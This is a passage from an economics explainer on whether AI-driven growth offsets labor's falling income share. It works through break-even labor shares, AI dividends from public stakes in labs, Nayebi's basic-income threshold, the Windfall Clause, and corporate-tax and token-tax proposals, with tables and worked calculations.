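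If labor's actual share is below the break-even share, workers would need a transfer equal to the difference, as a percentage of GDP. Tabarrok calculates this transfer for three views of AI. The pessimist, following the economist Daron Acemoglu, thinks AI can profitably replace only a little labor. The optimist thinks automation also creates new work for people. The techno-optimist, following Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, expects AI to displace three-quarters of labor income while the economy grows 10% a year. The dollar figures below apply Tabarrok's percentages to the 2025 economy after ten years of growth, assuming prices and population don't change.

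| View | Yearly growth | Break-even share | Labor's share | Transfer needed | In dollars a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 2.1% | 59.4% | 56.6% | 2.7% of GDP | $1.0 trillion |
| Optimist | 4.1% | 48.9% | 51.4% | None | None |
| Techno-optimist | 10% | 28.2% | 22.9% | 5.3% of GDP | $4.2 trillion |

(The pessimist's gap comes to 2.8% from the rounded figures shown.)

Tabarrok finds the techno-optimist's result the most surprising. Labor gets less than a quarter of GDP, but a transfer of about 5% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security, would restore what workers as a group had lost. The transfer is about $12,400 per resident, four times the pessimist's $3,000, and is easier to afford only because GDP has more than doubled.

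An AI dividend would be less able to cover workers' losses in the pessimist's future. Workers would need $1 trillion a year, almost three times what the Sanders fund could pay today, and AI would have added only 1% to output. The AI companies would probably be worth much less.

### Does Anthropic's extreme case pass the test?

GDP in Anthropic's extreme scenario is 32.4% larger by 2030 than without AI, so the break-even labor share is 60% ÷ 1.324, or 45.3%. The labor share in the scenario is 45.2%, so workers as a group come out almost exactly even, as Tabarrok (2026) pointed out in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*. When he ran the code behind Anthropic's scenarios for ten years instead of four, only the modest scenario required a transfer.

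The result depends heavily on how fast the economy can build data centers, power plants and other capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1% rise in the price of using capital increases its supply by 3%. If supply increases by only 1%, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21.3% larger instead of 32.4%, and the labor share falls to 41.2%. The break-even share is then 49.5%, so workers need a transfer of 8.3% of GDP. Labor income is about 17% lower than without AI, a loss of $3.1 trillion a year in the 2025 economy. If unlimited capital is available at the old price, labor income is 17% higher than without AI.

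Workers therefore do worse in an economy short of chips and electricity than in one with plenty of both. The shortage also makes AI's owners richer, because scarce capital earns more. This is one reason to think that labor's losses and the profits that would fund an AI dividend could rise together.

In a less dramatic case in the paper, workers lose more relative to what the economy gains. AI has the same reach and productivity as in the substantial scenario, but firms mostly use it to replace people, no new tasks appear, and capital is slow to expand. GDP is 7.2% larger by 2030, while total labor income is $1.3 trillion lower, a loss equal to 4.3% of what GDP would have been without AI. Fully compensating cognitive workers for their losses would take 84% of the economy's gain.

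### Must displacement bring growth?

Baker (2026), in *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom*, argues that if AI replaced millions of workers, productivity would by definition grow rapidly, because the economy would be producing far more per hour of work. Baker doubts that this will happen, but points out that when productivity grew about 3% a year from 1947 to 1973, wages rose with it, which he credits largely to unions.

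Higher productivity doesn't always mean higher GDP, though. Productivity is output divided by hours, so it also rises when output stays the same and hours fall. If 10% of workers lost their jobs and AI produced what they had produced, productivity would rise 11% and GDP wouldn't grow. At unchanged wages, the labor share would fall from 60% to 54%, and workers would lose $1.9 trillion a year.

Growth requires displaced people to produce something else, and it requires AI to do their old work cheaply. Suppose a firm replaces a worker who costs $98,000 a year, and the worker finds a job that pays $80,000:

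- If the AI uses $10,000 of computing and electricity, the firm saves $88,000 and the worker loses $18,000. The economy gains $70,000.
- If the AI uses $90,000 of them, the firm still saves $8,000 and so still makes the switch. The worker loses $18,000, and the economy is $10,000 worse off.
- If the AI uses $10,000 but the worker never finds another job, the firm saves $88,000, the worker loses $98,000, and the economy is again $10,000 worse off.

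Economists call AI of the second kind a "so-so technology", good enough to replace people but not much cheaper than they are. Current prices are evidence against this case in software, where agents complete some tasks for about 3% of what a person costs. The savings can be much smaller on harder work. The third case is harder to rule out because it depends on how the labor market adjusts rather than on how good AI becomes.

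Rearranging Tabarrok's formula gives the growth rate at which labor income matches its path without AI. The table shows this rate for each labor share after ten years. The last two columns show the yearly loss, in the 2025 economy, if growth stays at 2%.

| Labor share after ten years | Yearly growth needed | Loss if growth stays at 2% | Loss per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2.9% | $1.5 trillion | $4,500 |
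| 50% | 3.9% | $3.1 trillion | $9,000 |
| 45% | 5.0% | $4.6 trillion | $13,600 |
| 30% | 9.3% | $9.3 trillion | $27,100 |
| 22.9% | 12.3% | $11.5 trillion | $33,500 |

A little extra growth can offset a small fall in labor's share of income, but the losses are largest when the share falls steeply and growth is ordinary. A 15-point fall would cost each resident $13,600 a year, 13 times the check Sanders promises. Tabarrok acknowledges that redistribution becomes very difficult if AI brings ordinary growth and a dramatic fall in labor's share.

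In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Moll and Imas are very optimistic about what AI will be able to do, but they think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They regard 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline and note that even Anthropic's model reaches double digits only in its extreme scenario. At 4% growth, the break-even labor share is 49.4%. If growth were 5% and the labor share still fell to the techno-optimist's 22.9%, workers would need a transfer of 22% of GDP to break even.

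That combination is probably unlikely too, because the obstacles that slow growth, such as slow adoption by firms, also slow displacement. The labor share and GDP therefore change together in Anthropic's scenarios, and a forecaster who lowers the growth rate should usually lower displacement as well. The risk is an obstacle that slows growth without protecting jobs, such as a shortage of electricity or a long wait before displaced workers find other work.

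Growth forecasts depend heavily on their inputs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two 2024 papers, one by Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, that apply the same formula to different inputs. Acemoglu's inputs give a total productivity gain of under 1% over ten years, while Aghion and Bunel's central estimate is nearly that much every year.

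Growth also has to continue for as long as the labor share keeps falling. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) observes that in every standard model of automation, the labor share falls toward zero if automation goes far enough. Workers need not become poorer, because the break-even share also falls over time. At 10% growth, it is 28% after ten years, 13% after twenty and 6% after thirty. But if growth ended after ten years and the labor share kept falling, labor income would fall too.

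### Who loses when the total holds steady

Even if total labor income recovers, some workers, such as accountants, can lose their jobs while others, such as electricians, get raises. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9% of GDP would keep cognitive workers' income where it would have been without AI. That is $3.7 trillion a year in the 2025 economy, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined. The economy would gain almost three times as much as these workers would lose, so the gains could cover the transfer. Korinek and colleagues write that transfers on this scale in response to technological change have no precedent.

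Tabarrok thinks this makes the problem look too hard. He argues that part of the adjustment can happen without anyone changing careers, as when an accountant retires and a young person trains as a nurse instead. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5% of workers retire each year, or 25% in ten years. Cognitive employment falls 21.5% in the extreme scenario, so retirement could cover the whole fall over ten years. But it could cover less than half by 2030, and Tabarrok concedes that these channels do little by then. Retirement also doesn't help cognitive workers who keep their jobs, whose wages are 11.5% lower than they would have been.

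He also points to precedents. American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5% of GDP in 2020, and Britain paid slaveowners roughly 5% of GDP when it abolished slavery. But the unemployment benefits lasted for a short emergency and the payment to slaveowners was a single settlement, while cognitive workers would need 9% of GDP every year until they had adjusted. A third reply is that the government could raise the money to compensate workers by taxing consumption instead of wages.

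Individual losses are probably larger than the model implies. In the model, everyone in an occupation group earns the same wage, so a software engineer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full pay. But Dynan and colleagues review evidence that workers who lose jobs often earn less for years, and that those who lose them to new technology have larger long-run losses than the rest. A decade after telephone companies replaced operators with mechanical switches, the former operators tended to be in lower-paying occupations or to have stopped working. American towns hit by Chinese imports in the 2000s generally regained their employment, but almost all of the new jobs went to people other than the workers who had lost theirs.

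Total labor income can also hide losses because it includes the salaries of the highest earners. In the second of Dynan and colleagues' scenarios, GDP is 16% higher and the labor share hasn't changed, but four-fifths of the population have gained nothing. By Tabarrok's formula, workers would still be well ahead. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, also find that some kinds of workers lose while GDP rises, and that the tax needed to compensate them grows as AI improves.

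In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers lose $3.7 trillion. Dividing that amount equally among all residents would give each person $10,800, which would replace only 11% of the pay of a cognitive worker who had lost a $98,000 job. Much of the money would go to people whose wages had already risen by a third, such as electricians.

### Would tax revenue survive?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favors rapid adoption of technology, has made a similar calculation for federal tax revenue. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* estimates how far the labor share would have to fall before revenue fell. It assumes starting revenue of $4.7 trillion, a starting labor share of 57%, a 17% tax rate on labor income, and GDP growth at the average rate from 2004 to 2024. The labor share would have to drop to about 52% in a single year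 to push revenue below its starting level. For revenue to still be below that level in the tenth year, the labor share would have to fall to roughly 21% by then.

Revenue in this model is about 17% of GDP, the same as the tax rate on labor, which makes the sum easy to reproduce:

fall in labor share needed = 1 − (starting GDP ÷ later GDP)

GDP grew about 4.5% a year over that period, including inflation. At that rate, the labor share would have to fall 4.3 points after one year (1 − 1 ÷ 1.045). After ten years, GDP would be 1.55 times as large and the labor share would have to fall about 36 points, from 57% to 21%.

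ITIF compares revenue with its starting level in dollars, which is a much weaker test than Tabarrok's comparison of labor income with what it would have been without AI. With a constant labor share, revenue would have grown to about $7.3 trillion by the tenth year. A government that still collected $4.7 trillion would be $2.6 trillion a year short of that, and its revenue would buy less after ten years of rising prices. Workers would be earning 63% less than they would have with the same growth and a constant labor share, but ITIF's model would still show no loss of revenue.

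The model is too pessimistic in one respect, because it includes the tax lost on wages but not the tax gained on the profits that replace them. ITIF is optimistic mainly for a reason separate from this calculation. It expects displaced workers to move into new occupations, as they have before, and notes that the labor share mostly stayed between 57% and 64% from the 1950s to 2023.

RAND reaches a more worrying conclusion about the same budget. Taxes on labor provide about two-thirds of federal revenue, according to Wenger, so losing 10% of labor income would cut that revenue by close to 7%, or about $310 billion a year on ITIF's starting figure, before any new taxes on profits. The loss would be larger if high earners, who pay higher rates, lost the most. Price and Suresh (2026) simulate the displacement of 10% of the workforce and, separately, the replacement of all human labor in *Federal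 Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, the RAND study behind that brief. They find that federal revenue is highly vulnerable, and that the extent depends on whether displaced workers find jobs and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices.

Profits bring in less tax than salaries. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the government would collect about 15% of the extra capital income from AI, compared with an average of 25.9% of the income of the richest fifth of households. At those rates, the government loses about 11 cents in tax for each dollar that moves from a high earner's salary to an investor's profit.

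Even so, growth improves the federal budget in all four scenarios. In the fourth, where capital takes all the gains, federal debt after 30 years is lower than in the official projection by 49% of GDP. If the gains went to high earners' salaries as well as to capital, debt would be lower by 94% of GDP.

Much of that improvement depends on the government not spending more as the country gets richer. In the first scenario, debt is lower by 39% of GDP, and 30 of those points come from pensions and public services not keeping up with other people's incomes. Reason estimates that unemployment benefits, health coverage, retraining and other costs of displacement could also take 15% to 40% of the new tax revenue from AI, and more than 100% if the government also paid a universal benefit.

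## What share of GDP would the labs have to earn before dividends mattered?

If labor's share of income fell steeply while growth stayed ordinary, workers would lose trillions of dollars a year. An AI dividend could replace much of that only if the labs' profits were also in the trillions, because the public would receive only a fraction of what the labs distribute. The break-even profit share is the percentage of GDP that the labs' profits must reach for a given public stake to fund a given payment.

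### The break-even profit share

A fund that owns part of the labs receives the same part of the profits they distribute:

total payment = public stake × labs' distributed profits

Dividing both sides by GDP and by the stake gives the formula:

break-even profit share = payment as a share of GDP ÷ public stake

Paying every resident $1,000 a year would cost $342 billion, or 1.1% of 2025 GDP. If the public owned 5% of the labs, the labs would have to earn $6.8 trillion a year, or 22% of GDP, to cover this. If the public owned half, they would have to earn $684 billion, or 2.2% of GDP.

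The table applies the formula to four payments. One equals a tenth of all employee compensation, and the largest is a basic income that costs 11% of GDP, or about $12,600 per adult.

| Yearly payment | Cost, share of GDP | Profits needed, 5% stake | Profits needed, 20% stake | Profits needed, 50% stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 per resident | 1.1% | 22% of GDP | 5.5% | 2.2% |
| 10% of employee compensation | 5.1% | 102% | 25% | 10% |
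| $10,000 per adult | 8.7% | 175% | 44% | 17% |
| Basic income | 11% | 220% | 55% | 22% |

These figures assume that the labs distribute all their profits. If they reinvested half, every figure would double.

The labs' profits could in principle exceed US GDP, because American labs sell to the whole world, which produces about $110 trillion a year. But for a 5% stake to pay each American adult $10,000, those profits would have to equal 49% of world output.

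Growth makes a fixed payment easier to afford. If AI doubled GDP after inflation, $1,000 per resident would cost 0.55% of GDP, and funding it from a 5% stake in the labs would require lab profits of 11% of GDP instead of 22%. The labs would still have to earn $6.8 trillion. If the payment rose with wages, its share of GDP would fall only if GDP grew faster than wages.

All American corporations together now earn 12.2% of GDP after tax. With a 5% stake, the labs would have to earn 1.8 times that share to fund even the $1,000 payment. With a 50% stake, they could fund it by earning less than a fifth of that share, which is a lot for a few companies but conceivable. Replacing a tenth of compensation would require more than four-fifths of that share, even with a 50% stake.

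The labs are far below these levels. Anthropic has $81 billion of annualized revenue. OpenAI had $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Together that is $131 billion, or 0.4% of GDP, and some of it comes from customers abroad. The sum is rough because the two companies may not calculate annualized revenue the same way (Fortune, 2026).

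Anthropic had an operating loss in the third quarter, and OpenAI "remains far off from profitability", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Even if all of the two labs' revenue were profit, a 50% stake would pay each resident only $192 a year.

### Why an equal payment replaces so little of a lost job

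For an equal payment to all residents, the share of an average job that it replaces depends only on its cost:

individual replacement rate = payment as a share of GDP × (GDP per resident ÷ compensation per job)

GDP per resident was about $90,000 in 2025, and compensation per job was about $98,000. A dividend that costs 1% of GDP would therefore pay each resident about 0.9% of the average job's compensation. Replacing half of that compensation would take 54% of GDP, and replacing all of it would take 108%. Replacing only wages, about $81,000 per job, and not benefits would still take 90% of GDP.

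This formula doesn't include the number of people out of work. The table shows what happens if the public receives the 11% basic income, about $3.4 trillion a year, and AI eliminates different numbers of jobs.

| Jobs lost | Pay lost per year | Dividend ÷ all pay lost | Dividend per adult ÷ pay from one average job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $1.0 trillion | 347% | 13% |
| 80 million | $7.8 trillion | 43% | 13% |
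| 160 million (all) | $15.7 trillion | 22% | 13% |

If 10 million jobs are lost, the total dividend is more than three times the lost compensation. But each displaced worker recovers only an eighth of an average job's compensation, because most of the money goes to people who still have their jobs.

Comparing the payments with an average job's pay overstates the shortfall for low-paid workers. Someone whose job paid $30,000 would recover 42% of it from a $12,600 payment. A couple would receive two payments, together worth 26% of the pay from one average job. Most displaced workers also eventually find other work. If a worker moved from a $98,000 job to one that paid 15% less, the loss would be $14,700 a year. The $12,600 payment would cover 86% of that loss, and the $1,000 payment would cover 7%.

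Equal payments therefore work best against losses that are modest or widely shared, and worst against the permanent loss of a well-paid job.

### Nayebi's threshold for an AI-funded basic income

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, concludes in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) that AI 5 to 7 times as productive as today's automation could fund a basic income of 11% of GDP. The model is a stress test of whether governments could collect enough money. Nayebi doesn't recommend a basic income or predict when AI will reach that level.

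The model divides the economy into many tasks. Machines do 42% of them and people do the rest, and no new tasks appear. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.66. Because it is below 1, buyers can't easily replace one kind of task with another, so the work that people still do stays valuable even when the rest becomes cheap. Firms invest a constant share of output, so the capital stock settles at about 3.3 times yearly GDP.

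Nayebi measures AI's ability with a number γ (gamma), which is 1 for automation as it was before AI. The income that goes to owners of capital is then:

capital income ÷ GDP = (γ × α)^(1 ÷ σ) × (A × κ)^(1 − 1 ÷ σ)

The government collects a share Θ (theta) of this income, after subtracting the fraction c that goes on running AI systems and complying with rules:

public money ÷ GDP = Θ × (1 − c) × capital income ÷ GDP

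Setting public money equal to the cost of the payment, b, and solving for γ gives the threshold:

γ* = [b ÷ (Θ × (1 − c) × α^(1 ÷ σ) × (A × κ)^(1 − 1 ÷ σ))]^σ

| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | Payment as a share of GDP | 11% | $12,000 per adult in 2024 |
| Θ | Public share of capital income | 14.5% | Effective federal tax rate on corporate income |
| c | Operating and compliance costs | 60% | Estimates of OpenAI's margins and computing costs |
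| α | Share of tasks that machines do | 42% | World Economic Forum report on jobs |
| σ | Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.66 | Review of US estimates |
| κ | Capital ÷ yearly GDP | 3.3 | 22% saving rate, 5.6% depreciation, 1.1% growth |
| A | General productivity | 1.07 | Official productivity index |

With these values, capital income is 14% of GDP when γ is 1. The government keeps 14.5% × 40%, or 5.8%, of capital income. To raise 11% of GDP, it needs capital income of 11% ÷ 5.8%, or 190% of GDP. That is 13.5 times the starting level, and 13.5 raised to the power 0.66 gives a threshold of 5.6, Nayebi's central result. Raising the costs from 50% to 75% raises the threshold from 4.8 to 7.6.

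### Why the model looks more hopeful than the break-even table

Nayebi's model counts far more income than the labs' profits. It covers all capital income from tasks that machines do, including income from factory robots, ordinary software and computers unrelated to frontier labs. At γ = 1, this comes to about $4.4 trillion a year in the 2025 economy, more than all American corporations now earn after tax. It doesn't matter whether customers, cloud companies or labs receive the gains from AI, so long as the government can tax those gains.

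After costs, the public share is 5.8%, close to the 5% stake in the break-even table. The same division gives a requirement of 190% of GDP here and 220% in the table. The requirement sounds attainable because it is expressed as a multiple of AI productivity rather than as an amount of income.

But capital can't earn 190% of GDP, because capital and labor together receive only 100%. The formula doesn't enforce this limit. With Nayebi's values, capital income passes 100% of GDP when γ is about 3.6, well before the threshold of 5.6. A country could collect more than 100% of its GDP only by earning income abroad, which the model doesn't include.

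The result also depends on how γ enters the model. Because γ multiplies α, raising AI productivity 5.6 times has the same effect on capital's share of income as raising the share of tasks that machines do from 42% to 235%. In the more usual approach, better AI makes each machine produce more. With an elasticity below 1, that would lower capital's share, for the same reason that cheaper capital raises workers' share. At γ = 5.6 and the same ratio of capital to GDP, capital's share would fall from 14% to about 6%.

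Nayebi considered that version and rejected it because capability would then matter least when tasks are hardest to substitute for each other. But this muted effect is an economic result, and it lets people's wages rise as machines improve. Under Nayebi's alternative, better AI can also shrink the economy. With one unit each of capital and labor, doubling γ in the production equation cuts GDP by about 65%.

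The table shows how the result depends on the public share and on costs. The rows without costs apply if capital income is already net of running expenses, as profits are.

| Public share | Costs deducted | Capital income needed | AI productivity needed (γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.5% (Nayebi's US case) | 60% | 190% of GDP | 5.6 |
| 14.5% | None | 76% | 3.0 |
| 33% | 60% | 83% | 3.2 |
| 50% | 60% | 55% | 2.5 |
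| 50% | None | 22% | 1.3 |

With a public share of one-third, Nayebi's preferred target, the labs would have to earn less than 100% of GDP, but capital would still receive 83% of all income and labor 17%. Labor's share would be lower than the 22.9% in Tabarrok's techno-optimist case. With a public share of half, labor would keep about 45%, similar to its share in Anthropic's extreme scenario.

Another weakness is that capital starts with 14% of income in the model, compared with about 40% in most growth models. Starting at 40% would cut the threshold for γ from 5.6 to 2.8, but the income needed would still be 190% of GDP.

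Nayebi also compares countries, using their corporate tax rates as rough stand-ins for the public share. The threshold is 5.0 at Singapore's 17%, 4.2 at Norway's 22% and 3.5 at Japan's 29.7%. The required capital income is less than 100% of GDP only at Japan's rate. Nayebi points out that tax rates understate what some governments collect. Singapore's government, for example, can also spend up to half of the expected long-run returns on the country's reserves.

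At γ = 1, the model's government already collects 0.8% of GDP in corporate tax, and an actual government already spends what it collects. A dividend could use only revenue above that level, unless Congress cut other programs.

Nayebi's extension to markets with a few powerful sellers shows a conflict between competition and funding that applies to any AI dividend. If four equal firms supplied AI and a 1% rise in price reduced demand by 1%, the model would add pure profits worth 25% of output, and the threshold would fall from 5.6 to about 5.1. More competition would shrink those profits and raise the threshold. Nayebi stresses that the lower threshold doesn't make concentration desirable, since concentration also leaves customers and governments dependent on a few suppliers.

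### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a voluntary contract in which an AI company promises in advance to donate part of its profits if they ever exceed a set fraction of world output. A public stake pays something whenever a lab distributes profits, while the clause pays almost nothing until a company becomes richer than any in history. The illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the profits within its bracket.

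| Company's yearly profit before tax, share of world output | Share of profit in this bracket that it donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company earned 2% of today's world output, or $2.2 trillion:

- It would pay nothing on the first $110 billion.
- It would pay 1% of the next $990 billion, which is $9.9 billion.
- It would pay 20% of the remaining $1.1 trillion, which is $220 billion.

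The total is $230 billion, about 10% of the company's profit. Divided among 8.3 billion people, it comes to $28 each per year. That would be negligible for most Americans but nearly 3% of yearly income for someone living on $3 a day. If the money went only to Americans, they would get $672 each. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who would receive it and whether poorer countries would get more.

The payments are small because the thresholds are high. When the report came out, Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was the only firm with profits above 0.1% of world output. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06%, and no company in history had reached 1%. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, notes that even the most profitable company is several hundred billion dollars short of 1%.

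At a 10% discount rate, Anthropic's share price implies a first payout of $318 billion. If the company earned that much a year, it would owe about $2 billion, or 25 cents for each person in the world. If a single company earned $684 billion, a 50% stake in it could pay every American $1,000, while the company would owe each person in the world 69 cents. To pay everyone in the world $1,000 a year, one company would need profits of about 21.5% of world output.

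The clause also treats each company separately. If four labs each made profits equal to 0.9% of world output, or about $4 trillion in total, none would reach the 20% bracket. Together they would donate $35 billion, or about $4 per person. A single company with the same total profit would donate $582 billion, or $70 per person. Competition between labs could therefore keep windfall payments small even if AI replaced a great deal of work and the labs as a group were extremely profitable.

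High thresholds make the contract easier to sign, because directors must act in their company's interests and would struggle to justify a donation this large if they expected to make it. In a shorter paper with the same title, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) imagined a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion in 2060, when it would owe $488 billion a year. They estimated the cost of the promise, in today's terms, at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. Discounting payments that start in 2060 at their 10% rate gives closer to $1 billion. But the cost rises in proportion to the chance of success, so a company would find it harder to sign once a windfall became likely.

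Some critics would prefer to tax windfall profits. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a tax might be better overall but argue that persuading a few companies is easier than winning a political majority. A voluntary contract can also send money abroad, whereas governments spend most of their tax revenue at home.

Companies might still avoid paying. Anna Yelizarova, a founding researcher at the Windfall Trust, which works on sharing AI wealth globally, argues in *The Missing Institution* that the original clause is probably insufficient because companies can shift, hide or reinvest profits and put off reaching the threshold. She thinks shares are harder to evade because they give a legal claim on future value. But shares work only if the public buys into the right companies early. O'Keefe and colleagues considered basing payments on market capitalization instead. Managers would find that harder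 to manipulate without upsetting shareholders, but a company could then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

Jason Valenti, a product manager in Pennsylvania, has proposed a version in which a company starts paying when its profit reaches 0.25% of world output, about $275 billion, and pays 25% of any profit above 1% of world output. It counts all of a company's profits, so nobody has to decide which of them came from AI. A company that earned 2% of world output would pay at least $275 billion, or $33 per person, not much more than under the original schedule. Valenti would also charge large AI data centers a small fee on their electricity, but he expects the fund to collect only low billions of dollars and pay no dividends in its first decade.

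### How fast would the labs have to grow?

The next table shows how much revenue the labs would need to fund each payment under the most generous stake, 50%. It assumes a 30% profit margin, a payment that keeps pace with GDP, and nominal GDP growth of 4% a year. The starting point is OpenAI and Anthropic's current combined revenue, 0.4% of GDP.

| Yearly payment, 50% stake | Revenue needed, share of GDP | Multiple of today's share | Yearly revenue growth needed for ten years |
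|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 per resident | 7.4% | 18 | 39% |
| 10% of employee compensation | 34% | 85 | 62% |
| $10,000 per adult | 58% | 146 | 71% |
| Basic income | 73% | 183 | 75% |

Faster economic growth would raise the amount the labs must earn to reach a given share of GDP. The BEA estimates that real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, and the labs' earnings must grow faster than GDP for their share to rise.

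The labs' revenue has recently grown much faster than any rate in the table. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1,127% higher than a year before, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026). OpenAI's almost tripled over the same period, to $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Their combined quarterly revenue rose more than fivefold, from about $5 billion to $27 billion. If it only doubled each year, it would reach 7.4% of GDP in about four and a half years and 73% in about eight.

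The labs' growth has already become less steady. OpenAI's annualized revenue was flat from the end of September to the end of November, and its quarterly results were nearly 20% below its projections, EconoTimes reports. Anthropic warns in its latest filing that its growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). If the labs grew 26% a year, the rate Anthropic's share price requires at the same 30% margin, they would need about 15 years to reach 7.4% of GDP.

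Revenue also has to outgrow costs. Anthropic must pay $451.6 billion in purchase and lease commitments by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That averages more than $100 billion a year, more than the company's current revenue.

Even if AI replaced every employee in the United States and employers paid the labs the full $15.7 trillion that those workers earned in 2025, the labs' revenue would be 51% of GDP, less than the 58% or 73% needed for the two largest payments. With a 30% margin and a 50% stake, the public would receive $2.4 trillion a year, or $6,900 per resident. Foreign customers, higher margins or a larger economy could raise that sum. Charging less than the full wage, as labs do now for software work, would lower it.

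Investors expect much less than this. OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times. At a 10% discount rate and with payouts starting in 2037, that valuation implies a first payout of $227 billion. Adding Anthropic's $318 billion gives $545 billion, or about 1.1% of GDP in 2037. Payouts would have to be twice that for a 50% stake to fund the smallest payment in the table. At $545 billion, a 50% stake would pay each resident about $800 that year, and a 5% stake would pay $80.

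Peterson's figures for 2036 are somewhat higher. Under his stricter assumptions, OpenAI and Anthropic together need $2.8 trillion of revenue that year, or nearly 6% of US GDP. Paying each resident the equivalent of $1,000 today would require 7.4%.

The Windfall Clause would require even more growth from a single company. At a 30% margin, Anthropic would need revenue of $3.7 trillion, 45 times its current level, to reach the 20% bracket, and that threshold would rise as the world economy grew.

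## Would a broader tax base or narrower payments close the gap?

If the public owned half of the frontier labs, the labs would have to earn 2.2% of GDP to pay every resident a dividend of $1,000 a year. Other companies together already earn far more than that, and most people who would receive a universal payment haven't lost a job. The government could raise money from more of the economy, pay fewer people, or do both.

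### Taxing the profits of every company

American corporations earn $4.83 trillion a year before tax. A tax on all of those profits would collect part of AI's gains whether they went to a lab, a chipmaker or a bakery with a smaller payroll. The Congressional Budget Office expects the corporate income tax to raise $404 billion in 2026, compared with $1.8 trillion from payroll taxes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*.

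At the current corporate tax rate of 21%, each percentage point brings in about $19 billion. If companies didn't change their behavior, a rate of 28% would add $135 billion, which is 0.4% of GDP or $394 per resident. A return to 35%, the rate before 2018, would add $269 billion, or $787 per resident.

The tax base would grow if AI moved income from wages to profits. Suppose labor's share of income fell by 10 percentage points and about two-thirds of the loss became corporate profit, the same proportion as since 1980. Profits would rise by $2.1 trillion a year in the 2025 economy. A 35% tax on that increase would collect about $740 billion, a quarter of the $3.1 trillion that workers lost.

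The actual tax misses much of its base, raising $404 billion, or only 8% of pre-tax profits. Part of the difference arises because the official profit figure includes earnings abroad and the profits of companies whose owners pay the tax on their own returns. Deductions, credits and avoidance account for much of the rest. Even so, Reuven Avi-Yonah, a tax law professor at the University of Michigan, says in Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* that raising corporate taxes may be easier than taxing AI if the aim is only to recover lost revenue.

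### Baker's proposal to collect shares instead of tax

In an article for CEPR, the think tank he cofounded, Dean Baker proposes that every corporation give the government non-voting shares instead of paying corporate tax. The government's percentage would equal the tax rate, which is 21% today, and Congress could raise it to 25% or 30%. The government's shares would receive the same dividends and buyback terms as any others. This would make tax avoidance pointless, because a company couldn't reduce the government's share of the profits without reducing everyone else's.

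Avi-Yonah explains in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* that the change is smaller than it sounds, because the corporate tax already makes the government a kind of partner. The government takes 21% of the profit in good years and lets companies deduct past losses from later profits.

The government's 21% share of all pre-tax profits would be $1.01 trillion a year, two and a half times what the tax raises. But a shareholder receives cash only when a company pays it out. Companies would have to distribute 40% of their pre-tax profits for the government to collect as much as it does now. If they distributed half, the government would receive $507 billion, a gain of $103 billion, or about $300 per resident. The other half would stay in the companies and raise the value of the government's shares.

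AI companies rarely pay dividends, so the government could collect new shares from them every year and sell those for cash. Avi-Yonah warns that this could eventually leave private shareholders with almost nothing.

Baker opposes a fund that holds only AI shares. He argues that it would give President Trump's appointees more power over AI companies and help inflate a bubble in a stock market that already trades at nearly 40 times yearly earnings, more than twice the long-run average. His worry that public money would flow into AI stocks applies to a fund that buys shares, but not to the Sanders bill, which would have companies issue them for free.

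His objection to political control does apply to the Sanders bill, and non-voting shares would address it. Avi-Yonah, by contrast, thinks control is the main reason for the public to own part of an AI company, and he favors a "golden share" that gives the government special powers over the company's decisions.

### Taxing the use of AI

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, proposed an "AI Dividend" in April 2026 while running for Congress as a Democrat. According to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth*, the payments would begin only if AI displaced American workers on a meaningful scale. In *AI Is Moving Fast*, Bores names three possible triggers: a sustained decline in labor force participation, falling relative pay in affected sectors, or rapid AI-driven productivity growth without matching job growth. The money would fund direct payments, retraining and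 education, and public oversight of AI.

The triggers would need careful drafting. Participation in the American labor force has been falling since 2000, largely because the population is aging, so a trigger based on unadjusted participation could start the payments even if AI had not contributed to the decline.

Bores would fund the plan partly with a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process and that labs use to set prices. Current proposals for such taxes would raise little:

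- The investor Mark Cuban suggests less than 50 cents per million tokens and expects about $10 billion a year at first, according to Shark Tank Blog's *Mark Cuban Wants to Tax Every AI Token*. That is $29 per resident.
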